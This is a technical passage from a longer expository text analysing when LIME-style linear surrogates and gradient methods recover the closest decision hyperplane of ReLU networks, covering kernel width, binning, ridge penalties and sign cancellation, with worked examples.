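The surrogate fitted to the probability falls between the other two because the probability's gradient is p(1 − p) times the logit's gradient. This factor is 0.25 at the boundary and 0.007 at a logit of 5, so samples near the boundary affect the fit most. All three surrogates have the right signs, but they rank income above debt, whereas debt has the larger coefficient in the closest hyperplane.

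The regression reliably recovers the closest piece's direction only if that piece dominates the weighted sum. Let m₁n₁ be its term and R the sum of all the others. If the length of R is at most r · m₁, with r below 1, the coefficients are within arcsin(r) of the right direction. In the example, r is 0.43, so the error is at most about 25 degrees; the actual error is 15. Without dominance, the direction can still be right by coincidence, for example if the other pieces are parallel to the closest one or their components perpendicular to n₁ cancel.

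Dominance fails if other pieces are nearly as close, or if the closest piece covers little of its own hyperplane. It can also hold overall but fail for one feature. If a feature has a small coefficient in the closest piece, the surrogate gives it the wrong sign whenever the other pieces contribute more in the opposite direction.

### How many samples the fit needs

The formulas describe the limit of unlimited samples. For outputs between −1 and 1, Agarwal and colleagues prove that the fitted coefficients are within ε of that limit, with probability at least 1 − δ, if the number of samples n satisfies

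n ≥ C · d · ln(d/δ) / min(εσ², εσ³/‖x‖, ‖x‖, 1/σ²)².

Here d is the number of features and C is a constant. In a narrow neighbourhood the term εσ³/‖x‖ is usually the smallest, so halving the width σ multiplies the required number of samples by 64. The dependence on ‖x‖ is an artifact of the proof, since moving the origin doesn't change the slopes of a regression with an intercept.

Agarwal and colleagues' experiments required far fewer samples. They compared Continuous LIME with SmoothGrad on small neural networks trained on simulated, bankruptcy and online shopping data, with 2 to 15 features. At a variance of 1, about 100 samples were enough for the two methods to agree closely. Narrower neighbourhoods needed fewer samples, whereas the bound suggests they need more. They suspect that this discrepancy comes from their worst-case analysis. The networks were also smooth, and a smooth score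 is nearly linear in a narrow neighbourhood, so a few samples determine its slope.

Labels don't have this advantage. If a single hyperplane is four widths away, about one sample in 32,000 falls on the other side of it. With LIME's default of 5,000 samples, the chance of getting at least one such sample is about 15%. Without one, every coefficient is zero. So although the direction is exact at every distance, it is useful in practice only within a few widths of the boundary.

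### What binning does to a linear model

The average-gradient theorem doesn't cover the package's default setting, in which each feature becomes an indicator of the input's bin. For a linear model with slope a_j on feature j, the formula in *Explaining the Explainer* amounts to

β_j = a_j · (average of feature j inside the input's bin − average outside it),

with both averages taken over the weighted samples. For the model 10x₁ − 10x₂, the paper reports coefficients of about 11.4 and −4.1, a cosine of 0.90 with the true weights. The factor in brackets is zero when the weighted samples are centred on the middle of the bin. In the same example, changing the kernel width from 1 to 0.53 switches off the second feature, although it matters as much as the first.

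That analysis simplifies the package's weights and bins. In a follow-up paper, Garreau and von Luxburg analyse the default version, which weights a sample by the number of features whose bins differ from the input's. For a linear model, each coefficient is still the slope multiplied by a difference, now between the feature's average in the input's bin and the mean of its averages in the other bins, and it does not depend on the kernel width.

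Suppose the training incomes in the original loan example are spread evenly from 0 to 8 and the debts from 0 to 6. With four bins per feature, the applicant with income 5 and debt 2 gets these coefficients for the logit:

- Income: 3 · (5 − 3.67) = 4.
- Debt: −4 · (2.25 − 3.25) = 4.

Debt now has a positive coefficient because this applicant owes less than most, which favours approval. The coefficients reasonably describe how the applicant compares with others, but the coefficient vector (4, 4) has a cosine of −0.14 with the normal vector (3, −4).

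The number of bins can also push the surrogate's coefficients close to zero for features the model uses. Garreau and von Luxburg explained a linear model with ten features, for an input near the middle of evenly spread training data. The coefficients were clearly nonzero with four bins per feature but all close to zero with five, because the input then fell in the central bin of every feature.

The formula also covers bounded nonlinear models, including those that output labels. If the model outputs 1 inside a rectangle and 0 elsewhere, a feature can get a large coefficient at an input far from the rectangle because the input and the rectangle share a bin on that feature. Two inputs that fall in the same bin on every feature get the same explanation, apart from sampling noise, even if their closest separating hyperplanes differ.

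With the bins turned off, as in Patel's main experiment, each coefficient is a slope per standard deviation of its feature in the training data. Dividing the coefficient by that standard deviation gives the slope in the feature's original units.

### The ridge penalty and feature selection

Agarwal and colleagues also derive the coefficients under a ridge penalty of strength λ:

β = (Σ + λI)⁻¹ cov(a, f(a)).

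If the features are uncorrelated, a ridge penalty λ multiplies the coefficient of a feature with variance σ_j² by σ_j² / (σ_j² + λ). The direction of the coefficient vector is unchanged if the variances are equal, because all the coefficients shrink by the same factor, but unequal variances change it. For example, if the true slopes are (3, −4), the variances are 1 and 0.25, and λ is 0.25, the fit gives (2.4, −2.0), which reverses the features' ranking by coefficient magnitude. LIME's package avoids most of this distortion by fitting on standardised features.

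The penalty's strength depends on the total weight of the samples. The package uses λ = 1 against a sum of weighted errors, so the λ in the formula is 1 divided by the total weight. Garreau and von Luxburg found that the penalty makes virtually no difference with 5,000 samples and a wide kernel. With a narrow kernel, most weights are close to zero and the penalty dominates the fit. In *S-LIME* (2022), Gaudel, Galárraga and colleagues turned the bins off and explained a random forest's predictions about wines. Every coefficient was zero at a kernel width of 0.1. Tan and colleagues describe the same problem for images, where LIME switches regions of the picture on and off. At the default width of 0.25, a sample with one region switched off has a weight of about one ten-millionth. Both papers propose drawing the samples close to the input and weighting them equally, which avoids the problem.

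With uncorrelated features, feature selection sets the dropped coefficients to zero and, in the limit of many samples, leaves the rest unchanged. This limits how well the surrogate can match a normal vector that uses many features. If 23 features have coefficients of equal size in the normal vector and the fit keeps 6, the cosine between the surrogate's coefficients and the normal vector is at most 0.51. Because selection uses the averaged coefficients, it may also drop the feature that matters most in the closest hyperplane. In the network with the debt threshold, a surrogate limited to one feature at width 1 keeps income and drops debt, whichever of the three outputs the analyst uses.

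## How the width and centre of the neighbourhood change the answer

A surrogate recovers the closest hyperplane when that hyperplane's piece of the boundary dominates the fit. Whether it does depends on how wide the neighbourhood is, where its centre lies and whether the analyst fits scores or labels. A network with a single ReLU unit is enough to show all of this. Its logit is

s(z) = z₂ + 3 · ReLU(z₁ − 0.5) − 2,

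and the input to explain is x = (0, 0), where the logit is −2 and the label is 0.

Where z₁ is below 0.5, the unit is off and the gradient is (0, 1). The boundary there is the line z₂ = 2, which is 2 units from x. Where z₁ is above 0.5, the unit is on, the logit is 3z₁ + z₂ − 3.5, and the gradient is (3, 1). The boundary there is the line 3z₁ + z₂ = 3.5, which is 3.5/√10 = 1.11 units from x. The closest point to x on this second line is (1.05, 0.35). The unit is on at that point, so the point is on the network's actual boundary and the second line is the closest hyperplane.

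A surrogate that recovers the closest separating hyperplane gives feature 1 three times the coefficient of feature 2, so its coefficients point along (3, 1). The gradient at x points along (0, 1), which gives feature 1 no weight. The cosine between these directions is 1/√10 ≈ 0.32, so the gradient is about 72 degrees away from the correct direction.

### The same input at four widths

With Gaussian samples around x, a surrogate fitted to the logit returns the average gradient. The slope on z₂ is 1 everywhere. The slope on z₁ is 3 for samples with z₁ above 0.5 and 0 for the rest, so its average is 3 times the share of samples above 0.5. That share is Φ(−0.5/σ), where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. The ratio of the first coefficient to the second is therefore

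3Φ(−0.5/σ).

Since x lies on the side where the unit is off, the share stays below one half and the ratio stays below 1.5 at every width.

A surrogate fitted to labels returns the weighted sum of the two unit normals, m₁ · (3, 1)/√10 + m₂ · (0, 1). The weights are

m₁ = (φ(1.107/σ)/σ) · Φ(1.739/σ) and m₂ = (φ(2/σ)/σ) · Φ(0.5/σ),

where φ is the normal density. The numbers 1.107 and 2 are the distances to the two lines. The numbers 1.739 and 0.5 are the distances, along each line, from the foot of the perpendicular to the corner at (0.5, 2) where the pieces meet. At σ = 1 the weights are 0.207 and 0.037, the coefficients are (0.197, 0.103), and the ratio is 1.91. At σ = 0.5 the weights are 0.0688 and 0.0002, and the ratio is 2.97.

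The table gives the ratio for each kind of output, with the angle between the coefficients and (3, 1) in brackets. The values for probabilities come from numerical integration, and all of them assume unlimited samples.

| Width σ | Logit | Probability | Label | Samples with label 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 0.07 (68°) | 0.08 (67°) | 3.00 (0°) | 1 in 210,000 |
| 0.5 | 0.48 (46°) | 0.67 (38°) | 2.97 (0.2°) | 1.3% |
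| 1 | 0.93 (29°) | 1.14 (23°) | 1.91 (9°) | 15% |
| 2 | 1.20 (21°) | 1.08 (24°) | 1.13 (23°) | 37% |

As the neighbourhood narrows, a fit to the logit or the probability approaches the gradient at x, which is the wrong answer here, while a fit to labels approaches the closest hyperplane's normal vector. The fit to labels does so because the weight of a piece of the boundary falls exponentially with the square of its distance from x. Apart from the two Φ factors, m₂/m₁ equals exp(−(2² − 1.107²)/(2σ²)). With them, it is 0.18 at σ = 1 and 0.003 at σ = 0.5. Given unlimited samples, a narrow enough fit to labels also has the right direction for any ReLU network in which one piece is strictly closest to x and contains the foot of its own perpendicular.

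Widening the neighbourhood makes the distances matter less. In the limit, the two pieces have equal weight, and the label surrogate's ratio falls to 0.72 while the logit surrogate's rises towards 1.5. At σ = 2, the logit surrogate is already slightly better. This ordering is specific to this example. In a larger network, a wide neighbourhood would also include many more pieces and regions, and their average need not lie near the closest normal.

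### What a narrow fit to labels costs

The label surrogate is accurate at small widths, but that accuracy is hard to use because so few samples have label 1 (see the table's last column). At σ = 0.25, there is a 98% chance that all 5,000 samples land on the same side of the boundary, which makes every coefficient zero. Getting 100 samples with label 1 takes about 7,400 samples at σ = 0.5 and about 21 million at σ = 0.25.

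When only a few samples land on the other side, the coefficients are noisy. At σ = 0.5, sampling error tilts the coefficient vector by roughly 3 degrees (one standard deviation) with 5,000 samples and roughly 13 degrees with 200. With 200 samples, there is a 7% chance that none has label 1. At σ = 1, sampling error with 200 samples is only about 5 degrees, but the second piece adds a systematic error of 9 degrees, which more samples would not remove.

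Fitting to scores avoids this problem. The logit is exactly linear within 0.5 of x, so three samples that aren't on one line are enough to give (0, 1) without error. A narrow fit to scores is therefore stable but 72 degrees off, and repeating it with new random samples would not reveal the error.

### When the gradient at the input is enough

In the same network, the input (1, 0) has a logit of −0.5 and the unit is on. The line 3z₁ + z₂ = 3.5 is 0.16 away, and the region where the unit is on extends at least 0.5 in every direction. The gradient at this input is (3, 1), so a linear surrogate fitted to scores in a narrow neighbourhood recovers the closest hyperplane exactly from very few samples.

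Wang and colleagues give a condition that also covers inputs whose gradient is only approximately right. They call the gradient map (λ, δ)-locally robust at x if, for every point x′ within distance δ of x,

‖∇s(x′) − ∇s(x)‖ ≤ λ‖x′ − x‖.

Their Proposition 1 supposes that this holds and that the closest boundary point x′ lies within δ. Let n be the gradient at x′, which is normal to the boundary piece there. Then

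‖n − ∇s(x)‖ ≤ λ‖x − x′‖.

The bound follows from applying the definition at the closest boundary point. It constrains direction only if λ‖x − x′‖ is smaller than ‖∇s(x)‖, the length of the gradient at x. The angle between the gradient and the normal is then at most arcsin(λ‖x − x′‖ / ‖∇s(x)‖).

The bound is useless for the input (0, 0). Just beyond z₁ = 0.5, the gradient has changed by 3 over a distance of 0.5, so λ is at least 6. This makes the bound at least 6 · 1.107 ≈ 6.6, whereas the true gap is 3 and the gradient at x has length 1. More generally, finding λ requires a limit on how much the gradient changes anywhere in a ball that reaches the boundary, and somebody who knows the network that well could usually find the closest piece directly.

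The proposition is more useful for explaining which networks have informative gradients. Wang and colleagues tested this on ResNet50, an image classifier, by comparing the gradient at each image with the gradient at the nearest boundary point that several attacks could find. On ImageNet photographs, the average gap between the two gradients was 8.48 for a network with ordinary training and 0.41 for one trained to resist perturbations of Euclidean length up to 3, even though the boundary points found for the second network were almost five times as far from the images. On CIFAR-10, a set of small images, robust training lowered the gap from 59.9 to 1.23.

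These numbers can't be converted into angles because they are lengths of differences between gradients. They would also fall if robust training only shortened all the gradients. Both gradients are of the predicted class's score alone, whereas with many classes the boundary's normal vector is the difference between two classes' gradients. The experiment supports the trend, but it doesn't show how well a robust network's gradient matches the direction of the closest hyperplane.

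Theorem 1 of the same paper is the smoothing result behind its recommendation of SmoothGrad. It bounds the gap between the smoothed network's gradients at x and at the closest boundary point x′, and the bound shrinks in proportion to 1/σ. The theorem assumes that these gradients have length at least some fixed c between the two points, and the proof covers only a network of the form ReLU(w·x). The proof also replaces the distance between the points with a certified radius, which is only a lower bound on that distance, so the step is invalid unless the two are equal. The 1/σ rate still holds for this network, because the smoothed gradient of ReLU(w·x) is w · Φ(w·x/(σ‖w‖)) and Φ has a slope of at most 0.4, so the gap is at most 0.4 · ‖w‖ · ‖x − x′‖/σ.

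However, every gradient of ReLU(w·x) is a multiple of w, so the direction is fixed and the theorem bounds only a difference in length. It doesn't extend to networks whose linear pieces have gradients in different directions. In the network with the kink, both smoothed gradients approach (1.5, 1), which is 15 degrees off the correct direction. In the loan network, both also approach a single wrong direction.

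*Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) points out that *SmoothGrad*-style averages equal the gradient of a smoothed network only if the gradients keep their signs. Some versions average absolute values instead, so the result is not the gradient of any smoothed network and can't match a normal vector that has negative entries.

### Where LIME's defaults put the neighbourhood

So far the samples have been centred on the input. By default, the tabular version of LIME centres them on the mean of the training data and uses a kernel width of 0.75√d, where d is the number of features. The weights shift the neighbourhood only partway back towards the input.

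The calculation depends on the exact kernel. The 2016 paper's formula for the weight is exp(−D²/ν²), but a copy of the package's source code, Hugging Face's *lime tabular*, uses the square root of that, which is exp(−D²/(2ν²)). The same nominal width ν therefore gives a wider neighbourhood in the package. With binning off, the code measures D in standard deviations of the training data.

In those units, the samples follow a Gaussian with mean μ and standard deviation 1 in each feature. Multiplying its density by the weights gives another Gaussian, with

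centre = (ν²μ + x)/(ν² + 1) and σ² = ν²/(ν² + 1).

*Explaining the Explainer* derives the same centre in its analysis of a simplified LIME. With the default width, ν² = 0.5625d, so the share of the centre that comes from the training mean depends only on the number of features:

| Features | Share of the training mean | Share of the input | Width σ, in standard deviations |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 53% | 47% | 0.73 |
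| 5 | 74% | 26% | 0.86 |
| 10 | 85% | 15% | 0.92 |
| 30 | 94% | 6% | 0.97 |
| 100 | 98% | 2% | 0.99 |

With 10 features, the neighbourhood's centre is 85% of the way from the input to the training mean, and the neighbourhood is almost as wide as the training data. With 30 features, the neighbourhoods of two inputs have centres only 6% as far apart as the inputs, so their surrogates are nearly the same global regression. This is consistent with the similar slopes that Laugel and colleagues found for three inputs near differently oriented borders, although the pull towards the mean is weaker in their example because it has only two features.

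The shift in the neighbourhood's centre can matter more than its width. Suppose both features of the network with the kink have a standard deviation of 1 in the training data, and an analyst explains x = (0, 0) with the default width, fitting to the logit. If the training mean is at (−2, 0), the neighbourhood's centre is at (−1.06, 0), far from the kink, and the ratio of the coefficients is 0.05. If the training mean is at (2, 0), the centre is at (1.06, 0), past the kink, and the ratio is 2.34, which puts the surrogate's hyperplane within 5 degrees of the closest one. The two cases differ only in the training mean, and the surrogate happens to do well when that mean lies in the direction of the closest piece of the boundary.

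Adding features that the network ignores can change the answer. Adding eight such features with mean 0 to the second case raises the default width, moves the centre to 1.70 on the first feature, and changes the ratio from 2.34 to 2.71.

These formulas apply to dense numerical data with binning off, the default kernel and no feature selection. Other settings in the code change the picture:

- **Sampling around the input.** Setting `sample_around_instance` to true moves the centre to x but leaves σ as it was. With 10 features it is still 0.92 standard deviations, which is far from narrow.
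- **Binning.** With binning on, as it is by default, the Gaussian formulas don't hold, and the code never reaches the lines that use `sample_around_instance`, so that option has no effect on binned features.
- **Labels.** The code raises an error if a classifier returns a single list of labels. It does accept two columns of zeros and ones, one per class, so an analyst who wants a fit to labels can supply them in that form.

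Descriptions of LIME's default width differ. Gaudel and colleagues give it as 0.75, but the code multiplies this by √d, where d is the number of features. For the wine data they use, which has 13 features, the code's default would be 2.70. Kopper, in *LIME and Neighborhood*, a chapter of an online textbook, gives the default of LIME's R version as √d, or 3.61 for the same data. Studies that both report "default settings" may therefore use quite different neighbourhoods.

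### Why a small kernel width breaks LIME

Reducing the kernel width to narrow LIME's neighbourhood mostly discards samples, because the package draws them without regard to the width and weights them afterwards. For an input at the training mean, with d features and kernel width ν, the average weight of a sample is (ν²/(ν² + 1))^(d/2). With 13 features and ν = 0.1, this is about 10⁻¹³. The 5,000 samples then have a total weight of about 5 · 10⁻¹⁰, compared with a weight of 1 for the input itself, which the package includes as the first sample. The average weight is even smaller for inputs farther from the mean.

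In Gaudel and colleagues' wine experiment, every coefficient was zero at a width of 0.1, and their plot of the weights shows almost all of the weight on the input. For the two wines they examined across widths, the surrogate explained at most 60% of the variance in the random forest's output, and the fit did not improve steadily as the width grew. Increasing the width from 0.75 to 100 changed the order of the features.

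For tabular data, s-LIME draws equally weighted samples from a Gaussian with standard deviation σ around the input. If the model is differentiable at the input, the surrogate's coefficients approach the model's gradient as σ approaches zero. For decision trees and random forests, the coefficients approach zero because the model's output is constant between jumps. The coefficients of a narrow fit to labels approach zero for the same reason.

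Gaudel and colleagues compared s-LIME with LIME on neural networks with one hidden layer of 100 sigmoid units, using the width that gave each method its best average fit. s-LIME raised R² from 0.72 to 0.97 on a diabetes dataset and from 0.31 to 0.79 on COMPAS, which contains records of criminal defendants. On COMPAS, s-LIME also found all the features that a sparse logistic regression used, while LIME found 52%. The gradient of a logistic regression has the same direction everywhere, so a better estimate of it is also a better estimate of the boundary's normal vector. For the neural networks, the higher R² shows only that s-LIME describes the score near the input more accurately.

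### Choosing a width

There is no generally accepted way to choose the width. *Green LIME* (2025), which studies how to run LIME with fewer samples, describes the question as still under discussion and recommends a small width for highly non-linear models. *Evaluating Local Explainability Metrics for Machine Learning Models on Tabular Data* (2026) follows that advice, using a kernel width of 0.1 and 200 Gaussian samples per input. The effect of such a width depends on how far the samples spread. If their standard deviation is also around 0.1, the surrogate is close to the gradient at the input, but if it is around 1, hardly any sample keeps enough weight to affect the fit.

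Gaudel and colleagues recommend choosing the width by R². In their experiments, the widths that gave the highest R² were also the best for finding the features that interpretable models used. For a residual neural network that classifies the light curves of stars, the best width varied by a factor of 200 among three inputs, so a single width for a whole dataset would suit few of its inputs.

R² measures how well a plane fits the score, and a surrogate with a higher R² can be further from the closest hyperplane's direction. In the network with the kink, choosing the surrogate with the highest R² would give nearly the worst direction in the table. The logit surrogate's R² falls from 0.96 at σ = 0.25 to 0.76 at σ = 0.5 and 0.73 at σ = 1, while its angle from the correct direction falls from 68 to 29 degrees. The label surrogate at σ = 0.5 has an R² of only 0.09 but is off by 0.2 degrees.

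Average error has a similar weakness. Shrestha, Dubey and Liu (2025), in *Beyond Linear Surrogates*, tested LIME at six widths and measured the root mean square error of its predicted probabilities on fresh samples around each input. For a neural network trained on the wine data, the error was 0.064 at a width of 0.1, 0.499 at the default width and 0.811 at a width of 4. Predicting 0.5 for every sample would give an error of at most 0.5, so the surrogate was worse than a constant at the largest width. Shrestha and colleagues conclude that the default width isn't truly local. But the low error at small widths is less informative than it looks, because a network's output barely changes over a small neighbourhood and even a constant would fit it well. Their own method uses a piecewise-linear surrogate, which had a lower error than LIME for this network at all six widths. Because this surrogate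 can bend where the network bends, it no longer gives a single coefficient vector to compare with a hyperplane.

*Probabilistic Linear Explanations* (2026) shows the limits of average error in a different setting, where the features are binary. Of the sparse explanation methods it compares, LIME had the lowest error over the whole neighbourhood. The methods ranked differently when the test covered only neighbourhood samples that share the features named in the explanation. A surrogate with low average error can still be inaccurate in the region of interest. If that region is the area around the decision boundary, it may contain only a small share of the samples.

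Other methods use stability to choose the width. The survey *Which LIME should I trust?* covers OptiLIME, which automatically picks a width that balances stability against fidelity. Kopper tested LIME on simulated data with a known answer and recommends the smallest width at which the coefficients stay stable. In one simulation, a feature had a slope of 5 up to a threshold and 0 beyond it. LIME recovered the slope at the input only for kernel widths between about 0.1 and 0.7. Below that range, the coefficients varied widely across 100 repeated fits, and above it, they approached the feature's average slope over all the data. The usable range was narrower when the feature's slope changed twice. For a random forest that predicts daily bicycle rentals in Washington, Kopper found a plausible range for some days but not for others, where the explanation went directly from unstable to global as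 the width increased.

Kopper's target was the slope at the input. How useful the rule is for finding the closest hyperplane depends on whether the surrogate is fitted to scores or labels. With scores and samples drawn close to the input, the coefficients are most stable at the smallest widths, so the rule selects a width that gives the gradient at the input. With labels, the coefficients become stable only once enough samples fall on the other side of the boundary, so the rule selects roughly the narrowest neighbourhood that reaches the boundary. In the network with the kink, 5,000 samples allow a width of about 0.5, where the second piece contributes almost nothing. With 200 samples, the width has to be closer to 1, and the second piece turns the coefficients by 9 degrees.

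## How features with opposite signs on different hyperplanes cancel

A surrogate fitted to labels adds up the normal vectors of the boundary pieces in the region it samples. If a feature has opposite signs in two of these vectors, their contributions to its coefficient offset each other, so the feature can look unimportant even though both pieces depend on it.

One relevant feature is enough to show this. Suppose a network assigns label 1 when z lies between 1 and 2, and label 0 otherwise. (The logit 0.5 − |z − 1.5| does this with two ReLU units.) For the input z = 0, the closer boundary is at distance 1 and has the normal +1, because raising z across it leads to label 1. The farther boundary is at distance 2 and has the normal −1. With Gaussian samples of width σ around the input, the coefficient is

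β = φ(1/σ)/σ − φ(2/σ)/σ = (φ(1/σ)/σ) · (1 − exp(−3/(2σ²))).

The first factor is the coefficient that the closer boundary would give alone, and the second is the fraction of that coefficient that remains. This fraction is 78% at σ = 1 and 15% at σ = 3.

The closer of two whole parallel hyperplanes always has the larger weight, so the coefficient keeps the correct sign in this example. But midway between them, at z = 1.5, the coefficient is zero at every width σ, even though this feature alone decides the class and a change of 0.5 in either direction flips the label. A fit to the logit also gives zero there, because half the samples have slope +1 and half have slope −1. Near the midpoint, the coefficient is close to zero. At z = 1.4, the lower boundary is closer (0.4 against 0.6), but the upper boundary cancels 90% of its coefficient at σ = 1.

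### One coefficient shrinks while another survives

With two features, cancellation can affect one and spare the other, which changes the surrogate's direction. Take the network with the logit

g(z) = z₁ + |z₂| − 1

and the input x = (0, 0.2). The boundary is a V lying on its side, with its corner at (1, 0). Where z₂ is positive, the piece has the normal (1, 1) and is 0.57 from x. Where z₂ is negative, the piece has the normal (1, −1) and is 0.85 from x. The smallest change that flips the label adds 0.4 to each feature, so both matter equally.

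Both pieces have a positive sign for feature 1, so their contributions add up. For feature 2 they subtract. If m₁ is the weight of the closer piece and m₂ that of the farther one, the ratio of the second coefficient to the first is (m₁ − m₂)/(m₁ + m₂), with

m₁ = (φ(0.566/σ)/σ) · Φ(0.849/σ) and m₂ = (φ(0.849/σ)/σ) · Φ(0.566/σ).

For a fit to the logit, the ratio is the average slope on z₂, which is 2Φ(0.2/σ) − 1. The correct ratio is 1.

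| Width σ | Ratio, fit to labels | Ratio, fit to the logit | Samples with label 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 0.92 | 0.58 | 1.2% |
| 0.5 | 0.42 | 0.31 | 17% |
| 1 | 0.16 | 0.16 | 43% |
| 2 | 0.07 | 0.08 | 59% |

At σ = 1, a reader would conclude that feature 1 matters about six times as much as feature 2. Narrowing the neighbourhood improves both the logit fit and the label fit, because the gradient at x also happens to be (1, 1). The logit fit needs a width well below 0.2, the distance from x to the crease at z₂ = 0. The label fit is already close at a width of 0.25, but only about 60 of the 5,000 samples have label 1 at that width.

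LIME's default binning changes the result in this example but doesn't correct it. A binned coefficient compares ranges of values instead of measuring a slope, so the positive and negative sides of |z₂| no longer cancel. If the training values of z₂ follow a standard normal distribution, the coefficient for feature 2 is about −0.6. It is negative because the input's value, 0.2, is moderate and extreme values raise the logit. The coefficient is a fair description of the input's bin, but its sign is the opposite of feature 2's sign in the closest hyperplane.

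### Exclusive-or: both coefficients fade

Under exclusive-or, the label is 1 when exactly one of two features, z₁ and z₂, is positive. A ReLU network with four units and logit |z₁ − z₂| − |z₁ + z₂| has exactly the decision boundary this rule requires. The boundary consists of the two axes, and the normal to each axis reverses direction where they cross. Raising z₁ above zero changes the label to 1 if z₂ is negative and to 0 if z₂ is positive.

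For the input (0.5, −1), the closest hyperplane is z₁ = 0, with the normal (1, 0). The label surrogate's coefficients are

β₁ = (φ(0.5/σ)/σ) · (2Φ(1/σ) − 1) and β₂ = −(φ(1/σ)/σ) · (2Φ(0.5/σ) − 1).

In each product, the first factor is what a whole hyperplane would contribute, and the second is the fraction left after its two halves partly cancel. This fraction is 68% for feature 1 and 38% for feature 2 at σ = 1, and 26% and 13% at σ = 3. The fractions are smaller closer to the crossing, at 16% and 8% for the point (0.1, −0.2) with σ = 1. As the neighbourhood widens, the surrogate's direction approaches (1, −0.5), which is 27 degrees from the correct normal. Binning helps little because the average label is almost the same in every bin of either feature.

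Jia, Bailey and colleagues (2019) use exclusive-or to illustrate good and bad neighbourhoods in *Improving the Quality of Explanations with Local Embedding Perturbations*. With good samples, the surrogate's line runs close to the nearby boundary, and with bad samples it ends up far away. They attribute the failure to samples that leave the low-dimensional surface on which the data lie. In their drawing, the estimated local dimension is 1.54 at the input, 1.73 for the good samples and 3.61 for the bad ones. The formulas above suggest that the failure can also come from a neighbourhood that reaches across both axes, even when every sample is realistic.

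### How far pieces reverse a sign

A coefficient can also come out with the wrong sign if several farther pieces together outweigh the closest one. Suppose the label is 1 for z between 1 and 1.5 and also for z below −1.2. From the input z = 0, the closest boundary is at 1 and has a positive normal. The boundaries at −1.2 and 1.5 both have negative normals, so the coefficient is

β = (φ(1/σ) − φ(1.2/σ) − φ(1.5/σ)) / σ.

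The surrogate's coefficient on z is 0.054 at σ = 0.5 and −0.082 at σ = 1, and its sign changes at a width of about 0.75. At σ = 1, the surrogate points toward lowering z, which flips the label after a change of 1.2, even though raising z flips it after a change of only 1.

In networks with many features, the number of pieces matters as well as their distance. Let the closest piece be at distance 1, and let k other pieces be at distance 2, with coefficients of equal size and opposite sign for the feature in question. If all the pieces cover similar shares of their hyperplanes, the farther ones win once k exceeds exp(3/(2σ²)). Two are enough at σ = 2 and five at σ = 1, but it takes more than 400 at σ = 0.5. (Far pieces that share the closest one's sign would offset some of these, so only the balance counts.)

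A badly centred neighbourhood can reverse the sign of a coefficient even when distant pieces have no influence. Suppose an analyst explains x = (0, 0.2) in the network with |z₂|, fitting to the logit with binning off and LIME's default width. If the training mean is (0, −1) and both standard deviations are 1, the neighbourhood's centre lies at z₂ = −0.44, across the crease from the input. The surrogate's coefficients are then (1, −0.45), although the gradient at the input and the normal to the closest hyperplane are both (1, 1).

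Some tests cannot detect reversed signs. Jia and colleagues use the gradient at the closest boundary point as the correct answer, which suits the question well, but they score explanations by the absolute value of their cosine similarity to it. A surrogate equal to the gradient with every sign reversed would therefore get a perfect score.

### Two meanings of a small coefficient

A coefficient near zero may mean that the network ignores the feature, or that the feature is decisive in opposite directions on different pieces of the boundary. Garreau and von Luxburg proved that a feature the model doesn't use gets a LIME coefficient of zero, apart from sampling noise. The converse is false, because a feature the model does use can also get a coefficient of zero at the point midway between two parallel boundaries.

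*Explaining Data-Driven Decisions made by AI Systems* (Fernández-Loría, Provost and Han, 2020) gives an example using SHAP, a method that credits each feature with its average effect over all the orders in which features can be added. The example system has three on/off features and makes a positive decision when only feature 1 is on, when only feature 2 is on, or when all three are on. The input has all three on, so switching off any one of them reverses the decision. Over the six possible orders, adding feature 3 changes the decision by +1 twice, by −1 twice and not at all twice, so its SHAP weight is zero.

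A linear surrogate does no better on this system if the neighbourhood is wide. Its coefficients are 0.25, 0.25 and −0.25 when it is fitted with equal weights to all eight combinations of features, so feature 3 has the wrong sign. It correctly gives every feature a coefficient of 1 when it is fitted only to the input and the three combinations with one feature switched off. Fernández-Loría and colleagues recommend listing the smallest sets of features whose change would reverse the decision, instead of giving each feature one averaged weight. Here the list has three entries, one for each feature.

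Low-ranked features can also matter in tests on ordinary data. *Metamorphic Testing with the Rashomon Set* (2026) changed the features that SHAP and LIME ranked lowest in data on wine quality and Californian housing. On average, 26–33% of these features still affected predictions or explanations by more than the test's tolerance. The paper suggests this happens because all the features in these datasets carry some importance, and because features that rank low overall can interact with others at particular inputs. Cancellation would produce the same result, but the test doesn't distinguish it from these causes.

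An analyst who can query the network can test whether the feature matters by moving it up and down by itself and watching the label. In the network with |z₂|, the label flips when z₂ rises by 0.8 or falls by 1.2, so z₂ does matter. The test can miss features that matter only together. If a label requires both z₁ and z₂ to exceed 1, moving either one alone from (0, 0) does not change the label.

### What R² can reveal

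A high R² doesn't rule out cancellation. For the logit 3z₁ + |z₂| − 1 at the input (0, 0), the surrogate's coefficient for feature 2 is zero at every width, but the surrogate still explains 96% of the logit's variance because feature 1 accounts for most of it. If the network ignored feature 2 altogether, R² would be 1, and few readers would treat so small a difference as a warning.

A low R² is just as ambiguous when the analyst fits to labels, because a single distant hyperplane also produces one. R² becomes more informative alongside the share of samples with label 1. For Gaussian samples and a given share p, a single hyperplane produces the highest R² that any boundary can, which is

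φ(Φ⁻¹(p))² / (p(1 − p)).

If R² is clearly below the value a single hyperplane would give, and there are enough samples to rule out noise, the boundary within reach of the samples isn't a single hyperplane. In the network with |z₂|, 43% of the samples around x have label 1 at σ = 1. A single hyperplane with the same share would give an R² of 0.63, but the surrogate's R² is 0.47. For exclusive-or at (0.1, −0.2), a single hyperplane would give 0.64, but the surrogate's R² is 0.02.

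Even this comparison doesn't identify the feature that cancels, and a boundary that bends without conflicting signs also lowers R². To locate the conflict, the analyst can split the samples at some value of a feature and fit a separate surrogate to each half. In the network with |z₂|, a split at z₂ = 0 gives the logit slopes of +1 and −1 in z₂. Exclusive-or needs a split on the other feature, because the sign for z₁ depends on z₂. With many features, the analyst has many possible splits to try.

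### Averaging explanations over many inputs

Analysts often average explanations over a dataset to find out which features matter to the network overall. The average can cancel even if every individual explanation is perfect. Take the network with |z₂| and a set of inputs with label 0, half of them with positive z₂ and half with negative z₂. The closest normal is (1, 1) for the first half and (1, −1) for the second. The possible summaries are quite different:

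| Summary | Feature 1 | Feature 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Mean with signs | 1 | 0 |
| Mean of absolute values | 1 | 1 |
| Mean over inputs with z₂ > 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Mean over inputs with z₂ < 0 | 1 | −1 |

The signed mean makes feature 2 look irrelevant. Averaging absolute values shows that the feature matters but discards its sign, so a reader can't tell whether raising it helps. Taking a separate mean for each region preserves both importance and sign, if the analyst finds the right regions.

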